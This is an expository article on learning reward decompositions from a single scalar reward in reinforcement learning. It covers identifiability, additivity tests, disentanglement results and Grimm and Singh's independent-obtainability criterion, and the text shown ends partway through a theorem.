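# Automatically discovering reward components from a single scalar reward

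## What does it mean to split a reward, and why do it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a scalar, a single number that the agent receives after each action with no breakdown of where it came from. Often that number adds up several things. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine scores by shooting sharks and by rescuing divers, but the agent sees only the points. Reward decomposition means writing the reward as a sum of components (also called sub-rewards or reward channels), each of which accounts for one source of reward. Designers have mostly written these components by hand. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) addresses the harder problem of learning them from the total alone.

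### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and gives the agent a reward r(s, a). The agent chooses actions using its policy π, which assigns a probability to every action in every state.

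The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards from the present moment t on:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of future rewards in the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives three steps from now adds 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, to the return. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Many algorithms learn Q-values because an agent with good estimates can act by choosing the available action with the highest Q-value.

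### Monster-Treasure

A small game shows what splitting a reward involves. In *RD2* (2020), Lin, Yang and colleagues put an agent on a grid with a treasure chest and a wandering monster. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of +2, and colliding with the monster gives −2. If both happen in the same step, the total reward is 0. The state consists of the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure, six numbers in all.

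| What happens in the step | Treasure component | Monster component | Reward the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent reaches the treasure | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Agent hits the monster | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both at once | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Only the last column is available for training, and a 0 in it can mean that the agent met neither object or both. This ambiguity doesn't affect the total score, but it matters for learning about the world, because an agent that meets both objects at once should learn that the treasure square is worth 2 whenever the monster is somewhere else.

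The same ambiguity arises in training language models that act over many steps. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, give the example of two runs in a text-based science simulation that both end with a reward of 0.4. In one run, the agent fails to gather what the experiment needs. In the other, it gathers the right items but misreads the result. A standard training method applies the same correction to both runs, so it penalizes the second run's competent gathering for the misreading.

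### The additive form

The six coordinates of Monster-Treasure are state factors, and a decision problem whose state is such a list is a factored Markov decision process, provided that its rewards or transitions each depend on only a few of the factors. When the reward has this structure, it has an additive decomposition:

r(s, a) = r_1(s_1, a) + r_2(s_2, a) + … + r_K(s_K, a)

Here K is the number of components, and each s_i is a subset of the state's factors. The equation must hold for every state and action.

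Ideally, the parts s_1 to s_K would be disjoint, but a more workable requirement is that each part be small and contain something the others lack. In Monster-Treasure, whether the agent has reached the treasure depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and whether it has hit the monster depends on the positions of the agent and the monster. Each component needs four of the six coordinates, and both need the agent's two. The agent's position matters to nearly every component in nearly every game, so a method that required disjoint parts would fail on most tasks of interest.

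Splitting one step's reward by source differs from spreading a delayed reward over time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) takes a reward that arrives at the end of an episode and redistributes it over the earlier steps that contributed to it, without changing which policies are best. The two methods can be combined, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) describes splitting by type as orthogonal and complementary to splitting over time.

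### One objective throughout

In reward decomposition, the agent still maximises the sum of the components, and the environment has already fixed how much each one counts. In the game above, a treasure exactly cancels a collision because their rewards are +2 and −2. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, by contrast, someone has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, or at least choose from a set of compromises. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) train a separate value function on each component and observe that this amounts to using multi-objective learning as a tool for a single reward.

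The bookkeeping works because Q-values inherit the sum. If the reward is a sum of components, then so is the return, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For any one policy π, therefore,

Q^π(s, a) = Q_1^π(s, a) + … + Q_K^π(s, a),

where Q_i^π is the expected sub-return, the discounted sum of component i alone.

The component values are guaranteed to add up to the total value only when they all describe the same policy. If each component instead learns the value of the policy that would be best for that component, the sum describes something no single agent can do, since an agent cannot follow several policies at once. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, in its basic form, learns this way. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed it failing in a small grid with cliffs, gold bars and treasure. Standing directly below a treasure chest, the trained agent kept walking into a wall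 until the episode ran out. Stepping up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. After any other action, the gold component still predicted a later trip to the gold and the treasure component a later trip to the treasure, so staying put had a higher total value than finishing. They fix this by choosing the next action with the highest total across components and updating every component as if the agent will take that action. They prove that, with a table of values and under the standard conditions for Q-learning, the components then converge to their correct values under the best overall policy.

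van Seijen and colleagues knew that their target was generally not optimal and accepted this as the price of value functions that are easier to learn. For a game player that may be a fair trade. It is a poor one for anybody who wants to read the components as predictions of what the agent will actually collect.

### What components are good for

The oldest practical reason to split a reward is that each value function needs fewer inputs. Van Seijen and colleagues illustrate this with a 10 × 10 grid in which fruit can appear in ten places. A value function for the whole task must cover the agent's 100 possible positions and 1,024 patterns of present and absent fruit, which makes 102,400 combinations (somewhat fewer can occur, because each episode starts with exactly five fruits). The value function for one fruit needs only the agent's position and whether that fruit is present, which makes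 200 combinations. The difference is much larger in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where they estimate that the full state space has around 10^77 states. Their agent learned roughly 1,800 small value functions, each with about 10^3 states, few enough to store in a table.

In Monster-Treasure, the treasure component of the reward needs four coordinates, but its Q-value under the agent's real policy may need all six. A sensible agent takes a detour when the monster is in its way, so the time it needs to reach the treasure depends on the monster too. One solution is to compute every component's value under a policy that ignores the state and moves at random. The values then add up exactly, and each depends on few factors as long as the other objects do not block the agent or end the episode. van Seijen and colleagues got their best results on the fruit task this way, picking the action with the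 highest summed value under random movement. They report, with some surprise, that this gives good though not optimal behaviour in many navigation tasks. The reduction in inputs is a reason to expect discovered components to speed up learning, but only experiments can show by how much.

Components can also help to explain behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues ask why an agent in a racing game swerved: to get nearer the goal, or to avoid an obstacle? A single Q-value per action cannot settle it. With components one can subtract the Q-values of two actions term by term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent in Monster-Treasure is choosing between left and right:

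| Action | Treasure Q-value | Monster Q-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Right | 1.6 | −1.1 | 0.5 |

Left scores 0.4 higher overall. Right scores 0.4 higher on the treasure component, but left scores 0.8 higher on the monster component, so the agent is going left to avoid the monster and giving up some treasure. For tasks with many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

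MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use component values for debugging. They can tell from these values, for example, that the state lacks information the agent needs, or that one penalty is keeping the agent from exploring. All of this requires parts that a person can understand, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the technique as a split into comprehensible reward types. A designer who names the parts already understands them, but an algorithm that finds them may return parts that nobody can label, even if their sum is correct.

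The remaining reason is reuse. MacGlashan and colleagues put a weight on each component and point out that changing the weights leaves each component's prediction unchanged. If the monster in the table above becomes harmless, its weight becomes zero. The totals are then 1.2 for left and 1.6 for right, so the preferred action changes from left to right without any new experience. This couldn't be worked out from the undivided Q-values, 0.9 and 0.5. The new totals still describe the old policy, which avoids the monster, so the agent has more to learn before it plays the changed game well, but it starts with a usable estimate. There is some evidence that learned components can be reused too. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, trained a policy for each component that their method had found, gave those policies to an agent as ready-made actions, and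 saw some generalisation when they modified the game's reward.

### Components by design

Most work on split rewards starts from parts that people supply. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Q-Decomposition, a 2003 algorithm that takes the reward channels as given. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list more than a dozen reward terms for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2. The terms include 5 for a win, −1 for the death of one's own hero and 0.006 for each unit of gold. The team set them at the start from its knowledge of the game. Killing an enemy hero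 carries −0.6 because the kill also brings so much gold and experience that the designers wanted to reduce the total. OpenAI Five added all the terms together and learned a single value function, so it did not predict each term separately.

Hand-written rules are still in use. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences (2026)* splits Atari rewards by their size or sign. In *Pong*, it puts lost and won points in separate components, and in *AirRaid*, it gives rewards of 25, 50, 75 and 100 a component each. Such a rule infers the source from the reward's value, which works when different sources give different amounts and never give rewards at the same time. In Monster-Treasure, it would give the double event the same split as no event, because the reward is 0 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires the state as well as the reward. Without a designer, it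 also requires a criterion beyond the components adding up to the reward, because splitting the reward into two equal halves meets that requirement just as well as splitting it into treasure and monster.

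## Why does the total not determine its parts?

Splitting the reward into two equal halves is one of many decompositions that add up correctly but are uninformative. Grimm and Singh write that any decision problem has an "endless array" of decompositions, and Lin and colleagues list several for Monster-Treasure. Each cell below gives the first component and then the second. The function f can be any function of the agent's position alone, and here it equals 5 on the agent's current square.

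| Split | Nothing | Treasure only | Monster only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward the agent sees* | *0* | *+2* | *−2* | *0* |
| r/2 and r/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| r and 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| r + f and −f | 5, −5 | 7, −5 | 3, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Monster plus half the treasure, and the other half | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Treasure and monster | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 2, −2 |

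Every row adds up to the reward in every column. A network that learns its components by minimising the squared error (r − r_1 − r_2)² therefore reaches zero error with any of the five splits, and more data would not favour the last one. More generally, any function can serve as r_1 if r_2 is set to r − r_1.

Components are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as renumbering. If we assume only that the components add up to the reward, they are not identifiable. One obvious assumption to add is a limit on which state factors each component may use.

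### When the inputs are known

Suppose first that the two components have no factors in common, so that r(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). Let g′ and h′ be another pair with the same sum. Then

g(x) − g′(x) = h′(y) − h(y).

The left side does not change with y and the right side does not change with x, so both must equal a constant c. The components are unique except that a constant can move from one to the other. In a task that never ends, this hardly matters. With γ = 0.9, an extra 0.1 per step adds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to that component's Q-value for every action, so comparisons between actions stay the same. If some actions end the episode, the constant acts as a bonus for continuing it, and the comparisons change.

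In Monster-Treasure, both components need the agent's position. Write p for that position, m for the monster's and t for the treasure's, so that r = g(p, m) + h(p, t). The same subtraction gives

g(p, m) − g′(p, m) = h′(p, t) − h(p, t).

For any fixed p, the left side depends only on m and the right side only on t, so both equal a constant, which can differ for each p. The components are therefore unique only up to a function f(p), which can be added to one and subtracted from the other. Since every component may also depend on the agent's action, f may depend on the action too.

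This freedom is enough to reverse an explanation. Take again the agent that chooses between left and right, with treasure Q-values of 1.2 and 1.6 and monster Q-values of −0.3 and −1.1. Let f pay a small bonus on some squares to the right, so that its discounted sum is 1 if the agent goes right and 0 if it goes left. Now add f to the monster component and subtract it from the treasure component:

| Action | Treasure Q-value | Monster Q-value | Total |
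|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The totals and the behaviour are the same as before. But the agent now appears to go left for the treasure, despite slightly more trouble from the monster, whereas with the original components it went left to avoid the monster. Requiring the monster component to be zero whenever the agent is not touching the monster would determine f, but that requirement comes from knowing what a monster is, not from the rewards.

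### A test for additivity

It is also possible that no split with the given inputs exists. To find out, take two values of each input and compute

D = r(x, y) − r(x′, y) − r(x, y′) + r(x′, y′).

If r = g(x) + h(y), the terms cancel, so D = 0. Conversely, if D = 0 for all values, we can fix x′ and y′ and rearrange to get r(x, y) = r(x, y′) + [r(x′, y) − r(x′, y′)], which is a function of x plus a function of y.

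In Monster-Treasure, with the agent fixed on one square, x means the monster is there and y means the treasure is there, while x′ and y′ mean they are elsewhere. Then D = 0 − 2 − (−2) + 0 = 0, so the reward passes the test. A different game gives a reward of 1 if the agent is at a door and has the key, and 0 otherwise. Its D = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so no key component and door component can add up to this reward, and the two factors have to share a component.

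Decision theorists met the same problem with utility, a number that measures how much someone values an outcome. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, state the condition in terms of lotteries. Two attributes are additively independent if a person cares only about the probabilities of each attribute separately, not whether they tend to occur together. In their example, being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy only 2, wealthy only 1, and neither 0. A lottery that gives all four outcomes equal chances has an expected utility of 2. A lottery with equal chances of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are still one half each. The difference of 0.5 is a quarter of D, which is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2.

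Bacchus and Grove also cover components that share inputs. They prove that a utility function has the form f_1(X, Z) + f_2(Z, Y) exactly when X and Y are additively independent for each fixed value of Z. In Monster-Treasure, Z is the agent's position. Their main theorem shows that every utility function determines a graph that links two variables only if some component must contain both. The utility function therefore determines which variables belong together, even though the values of the components remain partly free.

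The graph misses some structure. If r = f_1(x, y) + f_2(y, z) + f_3(x, z), the graph links all three pairs of variables, just as it would if r could not be split into such a sum. Bacchus and Grove therefore define generalized additive independence, which applies the lottery condition to sets of variables that may overlap. It holds exactly when the utility is a sum of functions, one for each set, which is the form that reward decomposition uses.

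### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians have a standard way of choosing one split among the many. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, study models that add the effects of single variables to the effects of pairs. In such models, effects can move between the terms without changing any prediction. The key-and-door reward is an example. Let k and d be 1 if the agent has the key and is at the door, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product kd, but it is also

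0.25 + 0.5(k − 0.5) + 0.5(d − 0.5) + 0.25s,

where s is 1 if k and d are equal and −1 if they differ. In the first form the key is worthless by itself, while in the second it has an effect of its own.

Functional ANOVA, which extends the analysis of variance to arbitrary functions, gives the second form if all four combinations are equally common. It requires every term to average to zero over each of its variables, which leaves as little variance as possible in the joint terms. Lengerich and colleagues compute this decomposition by repeatedly moving the average of each row and column of a joint term into the simpler terms. The result is unique as long as the data distribution is not degenerate.

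A drawback is that the averages depend on how often each situation occurs. If the agent is at the door in only a tenth of its steps, whether or not it has the key, the key's own effect drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Lengerich and colleagues accept this and argue that effects are meaningful only relative to a data distribution. This dependence is awkward for a learning agent, because its data change as its policy improves, so the components would change even though the game had not. The unique answer can also look strange. If the agent hits the monster in one step out of ten, a monster term that averages to zero is −1.8 at a collision and +0.2 at every other step.

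### Factors that never vary separately

The uniqueness arguments assume that every combination of factor values occurs. Suppose instead that the monster always sits on the treasure. The agent then meets both or neither, and its reward is always 0. A treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2 fit these data, but so do 50 and −50, or 0 and 0. The additivity test does not help, because two of its four cases, treasure alone and monster alone, never occur.

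Components with disjoint inputs x and y can be unique up to a single constant even if some combinations of x and y never occur. To check this, we can link each value of x to every value of y that occurs with it. If the links join all the values into one group, only one constant is free. Each additional group adds another free constant. With the agent on a fixed square, the events "nothing", "treasure only" and "monster only" are enough to form one group. Additivity then predicts the correct reward of 0 for treasure and monster together, even if the agent has never seen both at once. However, these three events cannot test whether additivity holds. In the key-and-door game, the corresponding three events all give a reward of 0, so an additive model would predict 0 for the fourth, whose actual reward is 1.

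Interventions can supply the missing combinations. If a researcher moves only the treasure and holds the agent and the monster in place, then

r(p, m, t) − r(p, m, t′) = h(p, t) − h(p, t′),

and the monster component has cancelled. Unfortunately f(p) has cancelled too, so this experiment leaves it free. Taking the treasure out of the game altogether does fix it, if everyone agrees that an absent treasure pays nothing.

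Data from several environments can sometimes replace deliberate interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) gives an algorithm for hidden variables that cause one another. Under its assumptions, the algorithm recovers the causal graph exactly, but each recovered variable may still be mixed with a specified set of others.

### Learned coordinates can rotate

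An agent that plays from pixels does not get a list of factors. A neural network has to turn the image into numbers, and nothing forces those numbers to be the positions of objects. Suppose that the true factors are x and y and the reward is r = x + y. A network could equally well represent the state by

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2,

which are the same two axes turned by 45 degrees. In these coordinates r = √2·u, a single component, and v plays no part. Rotation can also create a split where there was none. The reward xy fails the additivity test in x and y, but it equals u²/2 − v²/2, which is a sum of one function of u and one of v. Whether a reward is additive thus depends on the coordinates.

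The states may give no reason to prefer x and y. If x and y are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with equal spread, then so are u and v. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent continuous factors, Gaussian or not, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the overall distribution unchanged. A method given only the observations therefore cannot distinguish the true factors from the mixed ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true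 factors.

Their theorem is about arbitrary data. Real data may still have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions match that structure. Reward decomposition has the reward as an additional signal, but in the example above the reward identifies only the direction u, which is the wrong one.

### What the positive theorems need

Since then, several groups have found assumptions under which the true factors are identifiable. The result closest to reward decomposition concerns images. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) consider images that are sums of one picture per object, where each picture depends on its own block of hidden variables. They prove that if a model of this form reconstructs the images perfectly, it recovers the blocks up to renumbering and changes within each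 block. The individual pictures are then determined except for constants that sum to zero, as in the derivation for disjoint inputs.

In experiments with two moving balls, the additive model scored an average of 91.5 out of 100 for matching the true heights, compared with 70.6 for a model without the additive form. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half, but the additive model could still generate such images.

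A scalar reward does not meet the conditions of this theorem. The pictures must depend on the hidden variables in a sufficiently nonlinear way, which requires a minimum number of observed values per example. The minimum is four for two single-number factors and ten for two balls that move in both directions. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while a reward has one. The nonlinearity is also necessary, since Lachapelle and colleagues show that when the pictures depend linearly on the hidden variables, those variables can be remixed freely, much as in r = x + y.

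*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) puts this theorem and several others in one framework that defines factors by how they act on the observations, not by their statistics. In this framework, additivity means the cross-derivative is zero, ∂²r/∂x∂y = 0, which is the test D = 0 for values very close together. Its theorems require the observation to determine the factors, at least locally, so they don't apply when the only observation is a scalar reward, because one number cannot determine two factors.

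Other theorems rely on sparsity, the assumption that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) start from a representation that is correct except for an unknown rotation. If one factor controls an object's position and another its colour, each affects its own set of observed variables. After a rotation that mixes them, each coordinate affects both sets. Zheng and colleagues therefore choose the rotation with the fewest dependencies between coordinates and observed variables. They prove that it recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set and there are no systematic cancellations. The theorem allows these sets to overlap, but in a related experiment by Matthes and colleagues, training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

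When the reward is the only observed variable, all factors that matter affect the same set of observed variables, so sparsity cannot distinguish them. For r = x + y, sparsity even favours the wrong answer, because the reward depends on both original coordinates but only one rotated coordinate. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) instead requires the factors' effects on the observations to be orthogonal. With a single reward, each effect is one number, and two numbers are orthogonal only if one of them is zero.

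Sparsity is more useful when the inputs are already known. The treasure and monster components are both zero in most states, and moving a nonzero f(p) between them would make them nonzero in many more. Maximizing the number of zeros therefore removes f. Without the limits on inputs, it would instead give r and 0, which have fewer nonzero values than the true split because r is zero when both events coincide.

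### Several rewards on the same state

Additional rewards can supply some of the missing observations. For example, if a second player in Monster-Treasure collects the same treasure but is immune to the monster, subtracting the second player's reward from the first's leaves only the monster component.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) similarly compares people. It assumes that everyone's judgements depend on the same legitimate qualities, and that each person may also respond to irrelevant ones. If no irrelevant quality influences everyone, the legitimate ones can be identified as a group, but not individually. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) generalises the comparison of overlaps. The variables it can separate depend on which hidden variables different groups of observed variables share.

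Richer feedback can help even when it comes from one person. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let an expert compare two runs and answer that one is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, the chance of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the runs and on how widely those differences vary across objectives. These two quantities determine the differences between the runs when there are two objectives, up to swapping the objectives, but not when there are three, because the differences can then be rotated without changing either quantity. For example, a run that is better by 3 on one objective and equal on the other two has the same chance of each answer as a run that is worse by 1 on one objective and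 better by 2 on the others.

Sun and Shi (2026), in *LOD*, use many reward series at once. Their method, latent objective discovery, is for teams of agents that each receive their own reward. It assumes that

R_t = Γ·F_t + noise,

where R_t lists the rewards of the N agents at step t and F_t lists the values of K hidden objectives, with K smaller than N. Each row of the matrix Γ holds one agent's weights on the objectives, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The method alternates between improving Γ and improving F_t so as to reduce the squared error, with a penalty on large values of F_t. It then learns one value function per objective, and each agent combines these using its own weights.

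In one of their tests, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. All three share the reward for coverage, but each is penalized only for its own collisions, so a collision lowers the rewards of only the agents involved. The factor model can use this difference between the agents' rewards. With two hidden objectives, the method learned better than a standard multi-agent algorithm when actions were continuous and about equally well when they were discrete.

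Neither better learning nor the model guarantees that the two objectives are coverage and collisions. Suppose three agents weight objectives F_1 and F_2 by (0.7, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7). Define G_1 = 0.7·F_1 + 0.3·F_2 and G_2 = 0.3·F_1 + 0.7·F_2. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) on G_1 and G_2 produce the same rewards and satisfy the same constraints. The penalty on large values is also lower for G_1 and G_2 than for the true objectives. The ambiguity would disappear if the data contained one agent that weighted only F_1 and another that weighted only F_2. Sun and Shi's convergence proof assumes that the estimated weights approach the correct ones.

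With a single reward series, the condition that K be smaller than N rules out even one objective. Without that condition, a model with two objectives is r = w_1·F_1 + w_2·F_2, and any choice of F_1 works if F_2 makes up the difference. The penalty selects a trivial solution, in which all the weight goes to one objective that is a slightly shrunken copy of the reward, and the other objective is zero.

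Sun and Shi face this problem when all agents share one reward, so they construct a separate series for each agent. They take the Q-value of the team's joint action and subtract the average Q-value over the actions that agent could have taken instead, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. In one test, five language-model agents with different roles answered questions about charts and received only a shared success-or-failure reward. The method improved faster than the standard algorithm early in training and stayed ahead. It does not solve the problem for a single agent, because the construction would produce only one series.

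## Can components be found by asking which policies earn them?

Even with a single reward series, a single agent's behaviour can provide extra information, because the agent can collect some rewards without collecting others. Grimm and Singh use this in their criterion, which treats each component as a resource and requires the best policy for collecting one resource to leave the others uncollected. Two treasures in opposite corners of a room meet this requirement, since an agent can fetch either one without the other. Splitting the reward into two equal halves fails it, because any policy that earns one half also earns the other.

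### The criterion

Take any proposed components R_1 to R_n of a reward that depends only on the state. Let π_j be the policy an agent would follow if R_j were its whole reward, and let U_ij(s) be the expected sub-return of component i when the agent starts in state s and follows π_j. If i = j, this number measures how well a policy collects its own component. Otherwise it measures how much the policy collects of a different one. Grimm and Singh add up each kind and average over starting states:

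J_nontrivial = E[sum of U_ii(s) over all i]

J_independent = E[sum of U_ij(s) over all i ≠ j]

J_disentangled = J_nontrivial − J_independent

The best decomposition is the one with the highest J_disentangled, or score for short. Each term can also have a weight, which is 1 for now.

Suppose the agent starts midway between two goals. Reaching either goal ends the episode and gives a reward whose discounted value at the start is v.

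| Split | J_nontrivial | J_independent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal each | 2v | 0 | 2v |
| Equal halves | v | v | 0 |
| Everything and zero | v | 0 to v | 0 to v |

When each component rewards a different goal, the two policies lead in opposite directions and neither collects the other component's reward. With equal halves, both components give v/2 at either goal, so each policy collects as much of the other component as of its own. In the last row, every policy is equally good for the zero component. If its policy never reaches a goal, J_independent is 0, and if it happens to go straight to one, J_independent is v. All three splits add up to the same reward, but the split with separate goals has the best score.

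### When one goal blocks the other

The ranking can change if the agent has to pass one goal to reach the other. For example, the agent might start at one end of a corridor, with goal B at the other end and goal A in between. Each goal gives its reward once, and neither ends the episode. After discounting, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.8. Each policy stands still when it has nothing left to collect.

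| Split | J_nontrivial | J_independent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Equal halves | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Everything and zero | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

The policy for B collects A on its way, which lowers the true split's score by 0.9. The policy for the zero component never moves, so the trivial split gets more than twice the score of the true one. The true split would score higher only if the zero component's policy happened to wander down the corridor and collect more than 0.9.

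Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, give a formal condition that the corridor violates. They study features, which are events specified in advance by a designer, such as picking up a red item. A set of features is independent if none of them occurs on the first step and if, for each feature, some trajectory from the start collects all of it and none of the others. In the corridor, no trajectory collects B without A.

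In Grimm and Singh's method, the policy for B is neither rewarded nor penalized for collecting A, so it walks over A whenever A lies on the shortest route, even if a detour exists. Alver and Precup train each policy with a positive reward for its own feature and a negative reward for every other, which creates an incentive to take the detour. Their theory assumes deterministic transitions, because if the environment sometimes pushes the agent onto a neighbouring square, no policy can guarantee collecting one feature alone.

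Under these assumptions, they prove that an agent with one independent policy per feature can collect the largest possible total reward on any new task that assigns a positive or negative reward to each feature. The agent computes what each stored policy would earn on the new task and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. It may take longer than necessary to collect the reward.

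The corridor also shows that the criterion depends on both the reward and the layout of the world. Adding a wall that leaves only one route to B can change the preferred components even though the reward function stays the same. In *RD2*, Lin and colleagues object that such methods constrain how the policies for different components behave, and propose a criterion that does not involve policies.

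### Learning the split

Grimm and Singh train a neural network that takes a state and outputs n numbers, F_1(s) to F_n(s). A softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1, and each component receives its share of the real reward:

R_i(s) = R(s) · exp(F_i(s)) / [exp(F_1(s)) + … + exp(F_n(s))]

For example, if F_1 = 2 and F_2 = 0, component 1 gets about 88% of the reward in that state. A share is never exactly 0, but it can be so small that a policy learns nothing from it. The components add up exactly to the reward throughout training. Every component is zero wherever the reward is zero, so the formula also removes the free function f(p) that could move between the treasure and monster components.

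Each component has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the state. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a component at random and let its Q-network play until the episode ends, mostly taking the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one. Store every step in a memory that all components share.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps for each component, replace the recorded rewards with that component's current shares, and update its Q-network.
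3. Draw a batch of stored states, reset the simulator to each one, and run every component's policy from there for 10 steps.
4. Add up how much of each component each policy collected, which gives estimates of all the U_ij.
5. Adjust the reward network in the direction that raises the score, treating the policies as fixed.

In principle, step 5 requires the best policy for every component after every change to the reward network. Finding these policies each time would be far too slow, so each update only moves the Q-networks slightly towards them. The Q-networks update every 4 steps of play and the reward network every 20, over 10 million steps. With 32 states in a batch, each update of the reward network needs at least 320 simulated steps per component. Eight components need at least 2,560 simulated steps for every 20 steps of ordinary play.

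The two kinds of network reinforce each other. If policy 1 reaches the left goal in its rollouts and policy 2 does not, the score rises when component 1 gets a larger share of the left goal's reward. Policy 1 then gets more reward for going left, and policy 2 gets less. This feedback can turn a small initial difference between the components into a clean split.

Grimm and Singh first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, where reaching a corner sends the agent to a random square. With two components, each covered the corners in one half of the grid. With three, one covered both top corners and the other two covered one bottom corner each. With four, each corner had its own component. Since all the corners give the same kind of reward, the method was separating rewards by location. By the same logic, it would leave two different kinds of reward together if every good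 policy for one also collected the other. On Atari games, too, the learned components mostly correspond to regions of the screen.

### Components that collapse to zero

Training did not always reach such a split. Grimm and Singh show three runs with four components on this grid, picked to illustrate different outcomes. One run put all four corners into a single component and left the other three components at zero. Another put three corners into one component and the fourth corner into a second. The third run separated all four corners. Its score kept rising, while the scores of the other two dropped early in training. The score therefore helps identify failed runs, and Grimm and Singh trained four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one that scored best.

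The feedback between the networks explains the failures. A component can gain reward only in places its policy reaches. If its share of the reward shrinks to almost nothing before its policy learns to reach any reward, the policy has nothing to learn from and the component stays at zero.

To counter this, Grimm and Singh multiply each U_ii by

α_ii = 10 · exp(−2U_ii) / [exp(−2U_11) + … + exp(−2U_nn)]

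and leave the weights in J_independent at 1. The smallest component now gets the largest weight, so J_nontrivial acts as a softened minimum. If one component is worth 1 and the other 0, their weights are about 1.2 and 8.8, and an improvement in the zero component counts more than seven times as much. Collapse became much rarer, and no other weighting they tried was as stable.

The weights also change which split scores highest. In the corridor, the true parts come first again, scoring about 7.6, against 6.8 for equal halves and 0.5 for giving one component everything and the other zero. But when the sources differ in size, the weights can make equal halves score highest. Suppose two goals each end the episode, as before, but one is worth 1 and the other 3. Without the weights, separate goals score 4 and equal halves score 0. With them, separate goals score about 10.4 and equal halves score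 12, because the smaller component is worth only 1 when the goals are separate, while each equal half is worth 1.5.

Training can get stuck at equal halves in this example. Both policies go to the larger goal, and if one component gains a larger share of that goal's reward, the weights push the other component's share back up. Grimm and Singh clip Atari rewards to between 0 and 1, which evens out the size of individual rewards, but one source may still give rewards much more often than another.

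### What the theorems guarantee

Grimm and Singh prove that sufficiently independent components have policies that visit different states. Suppose that no reward is negative and that, starting from s, policy i collects more of component i than policy j does, by a margin greater than C. Then

δ ≥ (1 − γ)·C / (2·R_max),

where R_max is the largest reward and δ is the total variation distance between the policies' visits to each state, with later visits discounted. This distance is 0 if the policies visit every state equally often and 1 if they have no states in common.

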